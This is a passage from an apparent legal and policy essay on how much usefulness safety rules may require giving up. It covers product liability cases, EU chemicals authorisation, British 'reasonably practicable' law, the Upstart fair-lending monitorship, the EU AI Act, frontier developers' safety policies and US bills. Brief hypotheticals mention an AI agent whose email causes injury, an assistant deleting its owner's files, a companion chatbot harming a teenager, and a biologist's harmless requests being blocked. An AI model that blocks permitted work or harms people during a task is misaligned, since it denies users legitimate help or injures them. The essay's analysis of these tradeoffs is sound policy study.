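| Motorised outriggers | The legs stay attached and deploy themselves | The lift would be heavier and bulkier, and users could still loosen the jacks |
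| Chain and padlock | The worker on the platform keeps the key to the jacks | The worker could leave the key below or throw it down |
| Block in place of two wheels | Users have to tilt the lift to move it | Every move would be harder |

Only some of these objections are about lost usefulness. In *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, Chief Justice Hecht also required an alternative design to be no less safe for other users. The automatic lowering design did badly because of this requirement.

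In *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, the court called the evidence for the four designs weak but didn't reject the claim on that ground. Genie won because the court thought the lift's danger too small to outweigh its usefulness. The danger was obvious, and the evidence included only three similar accidents, although Genie had sold more than 100,000 lifts in the series. The case is therefore a poor example of the different-product argument, but it shows how little usefulness a court may be willing to give up when a risk is rare. Justice Boyd dissented because he thought the jury should decide, although he would probably have sided with Genie as a juror.

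The different-product argument has spread furthest in medicine. Texas exempts drugs and medical devices from its statute, but courts applying Texas law have applied much the same requirement to them. Bexis (2023), a lawyer who defends such cases, describes a ruling that a mesh made of organic material can't be an alternative design for a synthetic one. In an earlier case, *Brockert v. Wyeth Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, a woman argued that the drug company should have left out one of its drug's ingredients. The court said that she was asking for a different product, the drug's predecessor, and held that she had shown no safer alternative (Brown, 2009).

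Some uses of the argument are harder to defend. Winston & Strawn's *Court Shatters Claims Involving Exploding Sunroof* reports on a driver whose panoramic sunroof shattered. He offered cars without one as an alternative design. The court called them different products, though most people would say that a car with an ordinary roof is still a car. He would probably have lost anyway, because he lacked evidence of what was wrong with the sunroof.

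If an AI agent sent an email that led to an injury, its developer could use the same argument and say that an agent unable to send email is a different product. *Caterpillar* would support the developer, because a general-purpose agent has so many uses that almost any restriction would limit some users. The argument would be much weaker if the proposed alternative were an agent that asks for approval before it sends anything. That agent can still do every job, though more slowly, and developers already sell agents that work this way.

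### Whose idea of usefulness counts

Courts also disagree about whose preferences define a product's function. In New York, the family of a smoker with lung cancer argued that two tobacco companies should have sold her cigarettes with less tar and nicotine. Judge Smith (2008), in *Adamo v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*, accepted that a jury could find such cigarettes safer. But he held that a cigarette's only function is to please smokers, and the family hadn't shown that smokers found light cigarettes as satisfying as regular ones. He compared light cigarettes to a less flammable wood sealer that takes hours longer to dry. A dissenting judge thought the companies should have had to prove that smokers wouldn't accept the safer product.

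The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts took a different view in *Evans v. Lorillard Tobacco Co* (2013). Marie Evans began smoking at 13, partly because people were giving away Newport cigarettes near her home. She once tried a supposedly less harmful brand and disliked the taste, which in New York would have counted as lost function. According to ASH, an anti-smoking group that quotes the ruling, the court asked how the safer cigarette would perform for a "rational, informed consumer" whose choices addiction had not distorted. On that test, it upheld the jury's finding that Newports were defective.

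The same court upheld another verdict in April 2026, in *Fontaine vs. Philip Morris USA Inc*. The jury had named three safer products that Philip Morris could have sold: cigarettes with very little nicotine, cigarettes that people can't inhale, and devices that heat tobacco without burning it. Justice Wolohojian (2026) dealt mainly with the size of the punitive damages, so the ruling adds little to the reasoning in *Evans*, but it shows that a jury may accept an alternative that many smokers would barely recognise as a cigarette.

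The Massachusetts approach makes more sense for products that people find hard to give up. If a developer made a companion chatbot less flattering and its heaviest users liked it less, their complaints would be poor evidence that the chatbot had become less useful. But a court using this approach has to imagine what people would want if they were free of the habit.

### Does the rule protect dangerous categories?

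The main criticism of the different-product rule is that it protects a product most when the danger comes from its defining feature. A whisky maker can't remove the alcohol and still sell whisky, so no alternative design exists and the maker isn't liable for a design defect. Twerski and Henderson distinguish a *marginal* comparison, between a product and a safer version of it, from an *aggregative* one, between the harm and the good done by a whole category of products. American courts make marginal comparisons but almost always refuse to make aggregative ones.

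Toke (1996), in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, sets out the case for letting courts judge whole categories of products. Consumers may not fully understand the risks of some products. If makers had to pay for the harm, they would sell fewer of the most dangerous ones, and they could spread the remaining cost over all buyers through higher prices. But Toke thinks courts should not decide whether society should have handguns or above-ground pools. By 1996, courts had accepted liability for a product category only three times, and legislatures had overridden each decision.

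The Restatement's comments leave room for a court to condemn a product with very high risks and hardly any social value, even if no safer design exists. Twerski and Henderson found that no court had used this exception in its first ten years. Judge Smith gave the usual reason in the cigarette case, which is that any ban on a lawful product should come from a legislature.

That is a good reason for courts to be cautious, but it depends on legislatures reviewing the products that courts leave alone. Sometimes legislatures instead restrict what courts can weigh. Texas, for example, doesn't allow someone injured by a gun to prove a design defect by weighing the gun's benefits against the danger it poses when fired.

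Medical device law goes furthest in protecting people with special needs. Bexis (2011) explains that under section 6(c) of the Restatement, a device's design is defective only if the device wouldn't be suitable for any patients. A device that is dangerous for most patients can therefore remain lawful because a few need it. This rule depends on doctors reliably identifying those few, so it would work badly for an AI system that anyone can open in a browser.

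### Suitable alternatives to hazardous chemicals

Under the EU's REACH regulation, companies need the European Commission's permission to keep using certain hazardous substances after a set date. For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, the applicant must show that the social and economic benefits of a use outweigh its risks and that no suitable alternative exists. The second condition applies however large the benefits are. When assessing an alternative, the Commission considers whether switching to it would reduce the overall risk and whether it is technically and economically feasible.

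The leading case concerned two lead chromate pigments, a yellow and a red. Lead chromate can cause cancer and harm unborn children, but it gives paints and plastics a strong colour that withstands heat and weather. Safer pigments were already on sale, but DCC Maastricht, the company that applied for permission, argued that those pigments couldn't match this combination of qualities in the uses it had listed.

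In 2016 the Commission granted permission on the condition that customers use the pigments only where nothing else performed well enough. Sweden challenged the decision in *Sweden v Commission* (T-837/16), and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2019 because the Commission had to find out whether suitable alternatives existed before giving permission, and the condition in effect left that question to the customers. The applicant had the burden of proof, so the Commission had to refuse if real doubt remained. The Commission appealed, and in 2021 the Court of Justice rejected its main arguments.

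Neither court fixed a percentage of performance that a suitable alternative may lose. The acceptable loss depends on the use. Suppose paint made with a safer pigment lasts eight years outdoors instead of ten. The owner of a bridge would have to paint it five times in 40 years instead of four, which is a nuisance, but the safer pigment would probably still be suitable. The same pigment would be useless in a plastic part that has to keep its colour at a temperature that destroys the pigment. A regulator can refuse to allow the more hazardous pigment in the bridge paint and still allow it in the plastic, whereas in *Caterpillar* one group's needs justified the same design for all buyers.

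The General Court also allowed for companies that can't switch immediately. If an alternative is suitable in general but not yet feasible for the applicant, the Commission may still permit the substance, provided the applicant submits a plan to replace it. This can give a company with old equipment time to change it, but not a permanent exemption.

The weakest point of the system is that the applicant describes what a substitute has to do. A pigment maker that asks for "this shade, this gloss and this resistance to heat" may have set requirements that only its own product meets. The burden of proof creates the opposite problem, because a supplier with hundreds of customers has to show that none of the listed uses has a suitable alternative, and it may not know exactly what each customer does with the pigment. A strict regulator could then refuse a use for lack of documentation, even though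 it has no substitute.

### Essential uses

The first step in the *essential use* test is to decide whether society needs a particular use of a chemical. The test comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under a 1992 decision, countries could keep using such a chemical only if the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no acceptable alternative was available. Asthma inhalers qualified for years while companies developed new propellants.

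In 2024, the European Commission published criteria for applying a similar test to the most harmful chemicals. They have no legal force until a particular law adopts them. An acceptable alternative must be safer than the original and perform well enough for society to accept, but it needn't perform as well. A bright yellow garden chair would probably fail the first part of the test, so its maker would have to use a duller pigment or sell chairs in another colour. A warning sign might pass if no other pigment was visible enough.

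This test can require people to give up a benefit entirely, which American courts refuse to do. It also means regulators don't have to assess every possible substitute for products that nobody needs. The objection is that the test gives almost no weight to small pleasures, even where the risk is tiny, although many of them together add up to a large benefit. Someone also has to decide what counts as essential, which was fairly easy for inhalers but would be much harder for a general-purpose AI system, because the same person may use it for medical questions and for jokes.

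### Gross disproportion

British workplace law takes its test of what is "reasonably practicable" from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Mr Edwards, a miner, died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed. The law required mine owners to make such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Coal Board argued that it couldn't afford to support every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal held that some roads were more dangerous than others and that the Board had to justify leaving this one unsupported. The Board had not done so, and Edwards's widow won.

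Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, "in money, time or trouble", that a precaution requires. The employer may leave out the precaution only if it shows a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers still have to do what is reasonably practicable, and an employer facing prosecution has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

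Employers sometimes succeed in showing that the law didn't require a precaution. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), the House of Lords held that the owner of a gypsum mine didn't have to install props throughout the mine, although a roof fall had killed a worker. A rare and hidden geological fault had caused the fall. Nothing like it had happened there for many years, and props would have given only limited protection.

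The courts have never said how large a disproportion is "gross". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main workplace regulator, has discussed numbers, which people now call *disproportion factors*. The employer has to take a precaution unless

sacrifice > disproportion factor × value of the risk reduction

In evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested about 2 when the risk was low and 10 when it was high. Its guidance gives these figures as a starting point for nuclear inspectors, not as a formula for all employers.

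Suppose a guard on a factory press costs £25,000 a year in lost production and prevents injuries valued at £10,000. The sacrifice is 2.5 times the benefit, so the employer has to fit the guard if the factor is 3 but not if it is 2. The factor plays the same role as the weight *w* in the calculation of net benefit. Using the office's read-only agent loses work worth about 1.9 times the expected harm it avoids, so a factor of 2 would just be enough to require it.

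The HSE also sorts risks into three bands by a person's yearly chance of death:

| Band | Workers | The public | What the HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above about 1 in 1,000 | Above about 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk until further steps would be grossly disproportionate |
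| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Below about 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty still applies |

These limits come from the regulator's guidance, not from the 1974 Act. Risks in the top band are ruled out absolutely, and the weighing happens mainly in the middle band. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers, partly because workers get paid for a job that brings the risk, while people living near a factory may gain nothing from it.

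Economists object to any factor above 1 because an employer that spends £10 million to prevent £1 million of harm might have prevented much more by spending the money elsewhere. But the employer keeps whatever it saves on safety while its workers bear the risk, and estimates of rare accidents are often too low. These are reasonable grounds for a factor above 1, though they don't establish whether it should be 2 or 10.

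The European Commission argued that the British rule was too lenient because EU law required employers to ensure safety even when this wasn't reasonably practicable. In 2007 the Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Commission hadn't shown that the rule breached the EU directive. Employers therefore kept a defence based on cost, although they have to prove it.

### The three limits compared

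What the law requires for the loader in *Caterpillar* depends heavily on who has the duty and for which task. A maker that sells one machine for many jobs can defend a removable cage because some buyers need to remove it. A British employer would have to justify working without the cage on each job. It could probably do so between the decks of a ship, where the loader wouldn't fit with the cage on. Justifying it in the warehouse would be much harder, because workers with a crane can take the cage off in half an hour and probably don't need much longer to put it back. A regulator that gave permission use by use, as in chemicals law, would probably make the same distinction.

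| | US product liability | EU chemicals authorisation | British workplace safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of usefulness the rule can demand** | A loss that the safety gain outweighs; in Texas, never a substantial one | Any loss that leaves the substitute suitable for the use; under an essential use test, possibly the whole use | Any loss that isn't grossly disproportionate to the risk |
| **Who has to prove the case** | Usually the injured person | The company that wants to use the substance | The employer |
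| **Users with special needs** | Their needs can justify a riskier design for all buyers | They can get permission for their own use, or time to switch | The employer can justify an exception for a particular job |

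## How AI rules and developers' policies treat lost usefulness

Most AI rules don't specify how much usefulness a system may lose in exchange for being safer. One of the most detailed attempts to answer this question for a working AI system was in consumer lending. A lending company and an outside monitor spent more than three years considering whether the company's model could approve more Black applicants without losing too much accuracy, but they never agreed.

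US fair-lending law has long included a kind of safer-alternatives requirement. A lending practice can be illegal if it has a *disparate impact*, meaning that it puts a protected group, such as a race or sex, at a disadvantage even though nobody intended it to. The traditional test has three steps:

1. Does the lender's model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
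3. Would a less discriminatory model still serve that need?

The harm here is the gap between groups, and the usefulness is the model's accuracy. A less accurate model leads a lender to make more bad loans or turn away more good customers, so the third step needs some limit on how much accuracy a lender must give up. Until 2026, the test in the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" with less disparity. Neither regulators nor courts had translated that phrase into a numerical limit.

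### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs a platform that uses AI to decide who can have a consumer loan and at what price, partly from information about applicants' education. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that applicants who had attended colleges serving mostly Black or Hispanic students were paying more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed this, but it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, test its model as an independent monitor and publish the findings. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*

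The third of the monitor's four reports, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. A lender that approved 60% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants, for example, would have a ratio of 80%. The monitor treated a ratio below 90% as a reason to look for a better model, not as proof of illegal discrimination.

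To create alternatives, the monitor dropped some of the model's inputs, changed its training settings, and retrained it. It scored each version on Upstart's own measure of error (lower is better), which covers both borrowers who default and those who repay early. The public reports leave out the measure's confidential details, so a "point" of error has no meaning outside them.

Upstart tests a model by dividing its past loans into equal parts. With five parts, it trains the model on four, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until it has left out each part once. The five scores differ, so their average is uncertain. The monitor estimated that if Upstart repeated the test on similar loans, the average would have a 68% chance of landing within 10 points of the first result and a 95% chance of landing within 20. It proposed that Upstart accept a less discriminatory model if

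error of the alternative − error of the existing model ≤ 10 points

An alternative also had to meet other conditions. For example, it couldn't create large new gaps for another group. Two of the alternatives show what the rule would have meant:

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 90% or more |
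| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4. But Upstart replaced the model before the monitor finished testing it, so the monitor recommended that Upstart use the method on future versions.

Upstart might have gained from either alternative, at least at first, because it earns a fee on each loan. The banks and investors that fund the loans would have borne the loss, and they might have taken their money elsewhere. The profit figures were also calculated as if the existing model was right about every borrower, but all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 overpredicted the least.

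### Whether a loss within the noise is a loss

The monitor mainly argued that Upstart launches a model knowing that its error could easily be 10 points higher than it was in testing. If Upstart can do business at that level of error, it can hardly say that an alternative with the same error fails to meet its needs.

Upstart replied that the monitor was making the wrong comparison. The company tests two models on the same loans and measures the difference between them. Suppose higher scores are worse, the existing model scores 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on five sets of loans, and the alternative scores 5 points higher on every set. The averages are 100 and 105. The existing model's average is uncertain by about 7 points, which is more than the 5-point gap, so the alternative passes the monitor's test despite doing worse on every set.

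Upstart had the better statistical argument. Much of the variation arises because some sets of loans are harder to predict than others, which affects both models. A lender that tolerates this variation still has a reason to avoid a less accurate model.

The monitor's range also depends on how much testing a lender does. With 15 parts instead of five, the range would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have passed. The monitor thought that range too narrow because the 15 results overlapped. But in general, a lender that tested more thoroughly would have to accept less loss, and it is strange for a legal duty to shrink because of more testing.

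An alternative can fall inside the existing model's range and still be less likely than that model to perform well. If each model's average varies by the same amount, the existing model has a 68% chance of landing in its 10-point range, while Model 2 has about a 63% chance of landing in that range and Model 4 about 29%. An alternative exactly 10 points worse would pass even though its chance would be about 48%.

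The monitor had a stronger argument about consistency. Some lenders, for instance, keep using a model until its accuracy has fallen by 5%, and then rebuild it. A lender that ignores such a fall when it happens by itself can't plausibly call the same fall unacceptable when accepting it would reduce discrimination. This argument doesn't depend on noise in the test, but it needs evidence of what the particular lender tolerates. Upstart usually wanted an improvement of at least one point before updating its model, which suggests that it didn't care about smaller differences, but Model 2's loss was nearly five times that threshold.

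The monitor also checked whether a performance loss seen in testing would last. It trained a simpler pair of models on loans from before December 2018. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better than the other model on two of the five sets. This evidence is useful but covers only one later quarter. The monitor had also used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, so later data indirectly gave the less discriminatory model some help.

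Both sides defended themselves to American Banker. Nat Hoopes of Upstart said that bank regulators had shown no sign of being comfortable with less accurate predictions of default, and recalled the subprime mortgage crisis. His warning fits Model 4 better than Model 2. Model 4 missed more of the people who would default, though its default predictions were right more often. The warning doesn't fit Model 2 well because the monitor found it as good as the existing model at predicting defaults, so its extra error probably came mostly from early repayments.

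Stephen Hayes of Relman Colfax said that models often do badly when conditions change, so a lender is probably wrong to think that half a percentage point in a test will decide whether it makes a profit. But investors choosing between loan platforms may still care about that half point.

The dispute ended without agreement, according to the monitor's last report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). By then, Upstart had adopted most of the other recommendations, including the 90% threshold for starting a search. It had also developed a new way to search for fairer models, but planned to use it mainly when the ratio fell below 80%, because of the cost. Upstart says its stricter standard can still lead to substantial improvements, but the monitor didn't verify this claim.

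The monitor warned that if the standard allowed no loss at all, a lender would rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and even an elaborate search for one could become "window-dressing". A developer usually trains the existing model to do as well as possible on one measure, so almost any change made for another reason will lower its score on that measure a little. A developer would face the same problem if it tuned an AI agent to finish as many tasks as possible and then looked for safer versions that finished just as many.

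Some loss therefore has to be tolerated, but noise is a poor basis for setting the limit. Upstart and its funders could instead have decided beforehand how large a fall in profit would matter to them, much as medical researchers set a non-inferiority margin before a trial.

### What remains of the lending rule

The federal government has since abandoned much of the rule behind the dispute. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, where it had been since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The change took effect on 21 July. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others,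 won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

The CFPB's main reason for the rule was that it reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits as covering only intentional discrimination. It also worried that lenders would balance their results by race to avoid being sued, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* quotes Brad Lipton, a former CFPB official, calling the rule an open invitation for big companies to discriminate.

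Two lawsuits challenge the change, and both involve participants in the Upstart dispute. BLDS, a firm that worked for the monitor, is a plaintiff in the first. The plaintiffs argue that the Supreme Court has read similar wording in employment law as covering effects, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027 and that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The Legal Defense Fund represents the plaintiffs in the second suit, which Rouzer (2026) announced in October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

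Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the matter to the courts. This was still only a proposal in August, according to a HUD notice (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that the CFPB's change therefore matters most for credit that isn't tied to a home, such as credit cards and personal loans. Upstart's model priced such loans.

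State law can still require lenders to give up some usefulness. New Jersey's first draft of its disparate-impact rules would have required a less discriminatory alternative to be "equally effective". The final version, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), drops those words. An alternative can qualify even if it is somewhat less efficient, costs more or takes more work. For instance, a landlord might have to assess applicants individually instead of rejecting everyone below a certain credit score.

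New Jersey still requires the alternative to serve the organisation's legitimate interest, but doesn't specify how well. *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025) called the change a source of concern for the organisations it covers. Upstart could have rejected Model 2 under the original wording by citing its 4.8 additional points of error, but under the final wording it would also have to explain why a model with that much more error no longer served its needs.

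### The EU's duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to eliminate or reduce the risks "as far as technically feasible" through the system's design, and then to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission's first draft used the stricter phrase "as far as possible".

That phrase came from EU law on medical devices, where it had already caused trouble. Device law now defines it so that a maker doesn't have to reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between benefits and risks. For example, some surgical tools cut tissue with an electric current. The law doesn't require their makers to reduce the risk of burns by turning the current down until the tool no longer works. As Fraser and Bello y Villarino note, the Commission copied the phrase into its AI draft without the definition.

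The Commission had insisted that device makers ignore economic considerations when reducing risks. The bodies that certify devices then complained that they couldn't tell when makers were allowed to stop reducing them. One published guide advised companies to put their cost analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected that AI companies would do the same, and that a rule meant to build trust would instead encourage them to hide their reasons.

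They preferred a test of reasonableness based on negligence law, with four factors: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what the precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the activity's usefulness. Speed limits show why the last factor is needed. A limit of 5 km/h would prevent many deaths and cost little to introduce, but it would make cars nearly useless. Under this test, a company also shouldn't release a system if the risk is still too high for the benefits after the company has done everything feasible to reduce it.

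The main objection is that this leaves a company's engineers to decide what the public should put up with, even though the company saves money by deciding in its own favour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take the objection seriously and answer that regulators should give detailed guidance and that the people affected should have a say. This would help, but a company would still make most of the individual judgements before anyone outside saw the system.

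The final text is a compromise that uses the European Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" and adopts the member governments' idea of covering only risks that a supplier can "reasonably" reduce through design or by giving users information. It leaves out a Parliament amendment under which a company would have weighed its safety measures against the system's benefits.

Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applicants from their CVs and recorded interviews. Without the recordings, the tool would be less likely to mark people down for an accent or a disability, but its scores would also be less accurate. Leaving out the recordings is technically feasible. On a strict reading of the rule, the company has to do it, however much accuracy the tool loses. On a looser reading, the company can't "reasonably" reduce a risk if doing so would ruin the tool.

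The looser reading seems more likely to last, because the Act ties the duty to a system's intended purpose, and a design that can't serve that purpose isn't really a version of the same system. But the company defines the purpose, and it could describe the tool as one that "scores recorded interviews", which would rule out the safer design. A regulator should therefore ask what employers need the scores for.

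Nobody has tested either reading yet. The duty was supposed to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments agreed to move the date to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

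### An easier path for weaker models

A different part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code has lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. For example, the developer may not need outside evaluators.

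Lower capability does count towards this status. The new model must score no higher than the older one on the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. It also must not introduce a materially different way of causing the harm, and the developer must not know of any other change likely to increase the risk, such as weaker safeguards.

The condition about scores makes the comparison cautious. Suppose a developer improves a model's biology skills and gives it a much better filter. The public version might be safer than the old one, but its higher scores would still rule out the easier path. This is sensible as long as nobody knows whether the filter works, and the developer can still release the model after a full assessment.

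The code doesn't require developers to choose a weaker model or to measure what users would lose with it. But it makes a weaker model cheaper to release, which may influence a developer choosing between two versions that are almost equally useful. The saving probably wouldn't matter for a flagship model, where the stronger version's extra revenue would far exceed the cost of testing.

### Developers' own policies

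Anthropic's policy accounts for lost usefulness more explicitly than the EU rules do. In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if it didn't have the right safeguards ready. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now must make a reasoned judgment about whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If the argument depends on marginal risk, for instance because competitors already offer something equally dangerous, the decision needs extra approval.

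There is a good case for the change. A fixed threshold doesn't account for what people lose when a company holds a model back, and a company that weighs benefits privately might as well do it in writing. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan also told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on.

Critics reply that the old promise had a stopping point that outsiders could check. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that without such thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The company weighing the benefits also earns money from the release. It has mostly described its models' risks in words such as "low", so outsiders don't know the size of the risk and can't check whether the benefits outweigh it.

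The extra approval helps guard against the weakest kind of argument, in which each developer excuses its own model by pointing to other developers' models. It would help more if the approvers had no stake in the release and published their reasons.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no general step for weighing benefits. When a model reaches what the framework calls "High" capability, OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under this wording, no amount of lost usefulness would excuse a missing safeguard. But "sufficiently" leaves room for judgement, and a company may be more lenient when a safeguard would annoy its customers.

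The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This exception depends on marginal risk, as Anthropic's does, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to show that the benefits justify the risk.

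The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly to OpenAI's. When a model reaches a critical level of capability, the company must show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level before a public release. The framework doesn't set a figure for "acceptable", so the model's benefits could affect the decision without appearing in the written case.

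A biologist whose harmless requests keep being blocked might therefore do better under Anthropic's policy, because it gives the company an explicit reason to count that loss. Someone worried about a biological attack might prefer a rule like OpenAI's, which at least doesn't give the company a reason to treat sales as offsetting the danger. But all three companies can rewrite their policies, so neither person can rely on them as they could on a law.

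### Proposals in the United States

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let courts decide how much usefulness a developer should have given up, using a test much like the reasonable alternative design test in product liability law. The injured person wouldn't need to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". That exception could matter for a product whose danger comes from its main feature.

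Suppose a teenager came to harm after months of talking to a companion chatbot, and his family proposed a version that disagreed more often and ended long conversations. The developer might answer that, in its tests, users spent 20% less time with that version. As in the cigarette cases, the result would depend on whether the court counted that time as a benefit.

Three federal proposals from 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would rely on a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. None had become law by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

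Blocking a model can cause a much larger loss of usefulness than ordering a better filter, because everyone loses the model, including people who would never have used it dangerously. A regulator that could also approve a model for vetted users only could prevent much of the harm with less loss of usefulness.

The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The government would then not have to estimate how much usefulness a safeguard takes from users. A developer that expected to pay $3 million a year for harm to third parties would have a reason to add a filter that prevented most of it, as long as the filter cost the company less than it saved. Liability works for harms that a company can pay for, but not for a disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

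## Setting the limit on lost usefulness in a requirement

Anyone who drafts a safer-alternatives requirement for AI has to decide how much task value it can make a developer or deployer give up. The main options, in order of the largest loss they could demand, are:

| Limit | The rule requires a safer option if | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|
| No measurable loss | tests find no loss beyond a small margin | Minor harms that are easy to put right |
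| No substantial loss | the option still does the job nearly as well | Moderate harms to the system's own users |
| The value of the risk reduction | the loss is worth no more than the harm avoided | Common harms that people can measure and pay for |
| A multiple of that value | the loss is worth no more than, say, three times the harm avoided | Serious harms to outsiders |
| An absolute ceiling | the present option is above the ceiling, however large the loss | Catastrophic harms that nobody can reverse or pay for |

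Which rule demands more can depend on the case. Suppose a filter would cost a company 2% of $1 million of work, or $20,000, and prevent $5,000 of harm. A rule that requires a filter unless the loss is substantial would require this one, because 2% is a small share. A rule that limits the loss to the value of the harm prevented would not. A drafter who dislikes the first result can apply both limits.

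### Matching the limit to the harm

A limit of no measurable loss doesn't require assigning a value to harm, so it is easy to enforce for everyday choices, such as giving an agent a calendar tool instead of the whole workspace. But the rule must set a margin in advance for how large a loss counts, which Upstart and its monitor never agreed on. Without a margin, a company could escape the rule by running so many tests that even a trivial loss became measurable.

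A limit of no substantial loss of usefulness stops a required safeguard from ruining a product that people have paid for. It suits harms to users, such as an assistant deleting its owner's files, because users can decide whether a riskier tool is worth having. It works badly for harms to other people because it doesn't depend on how much harm the safer option prevents. A developer could refuse a filter that reduced the product's task value by 20%, or $20,000, even if the filter would save other people $200,000.

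Limiting lost usefulness to the value of the risk reduction produces the most net benefit if the estimates are right. This limit is fairest when the people harmed get compensation. It suits misdirected invoices, for example, because an office can count them and pay for the damage.

There are good reasons to demand more when outsiders bear the risk. They gain nothing from the system, and they usually can't refuse the risk or negotiate a price for accepting it. The company also makes the estimates and keeps the savings, so its mistakes are likely to favour the riskier option. HSE lets the disproportion factor rise with the risk. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a review for the British prime minister, reports that in practice the factor for a nuclear installation falls from 10 at the regulator's upper risk level to 1 at the level where the regulator stops pressing for improvements.

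A drafter should keep these reasons separate, though. If the estimate of harm already uses the most pessimistic plausible figures, raising the factor to allow for underestimates counts the same caution twice. If a company fully compensated everyone it harmed, most of the argument about outsiders would no longer apply.

A ceiling is for harms so large that no factor would be reliable. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats the two kinds of limit separately. Under its *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a risk can still be unacceptable after an operator has done everything practicable to reduce it. If an ageing plant reaches that point, ONR expects the operator to stop running it unless there is no safer alternative.

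### Three configurations, compared in order

Suppose a company has good estimates of how three configurations of an agent perform per 1,000 tasks. A completed task is worth $50, and an incident, such as a leaked file, costs $2,000.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Task value | Incidents | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 840 | $42,000 | 4 | $8,000 | $34,000 |
| B | 770 | $38,500 | 1 | $2,000 | $36,500 |
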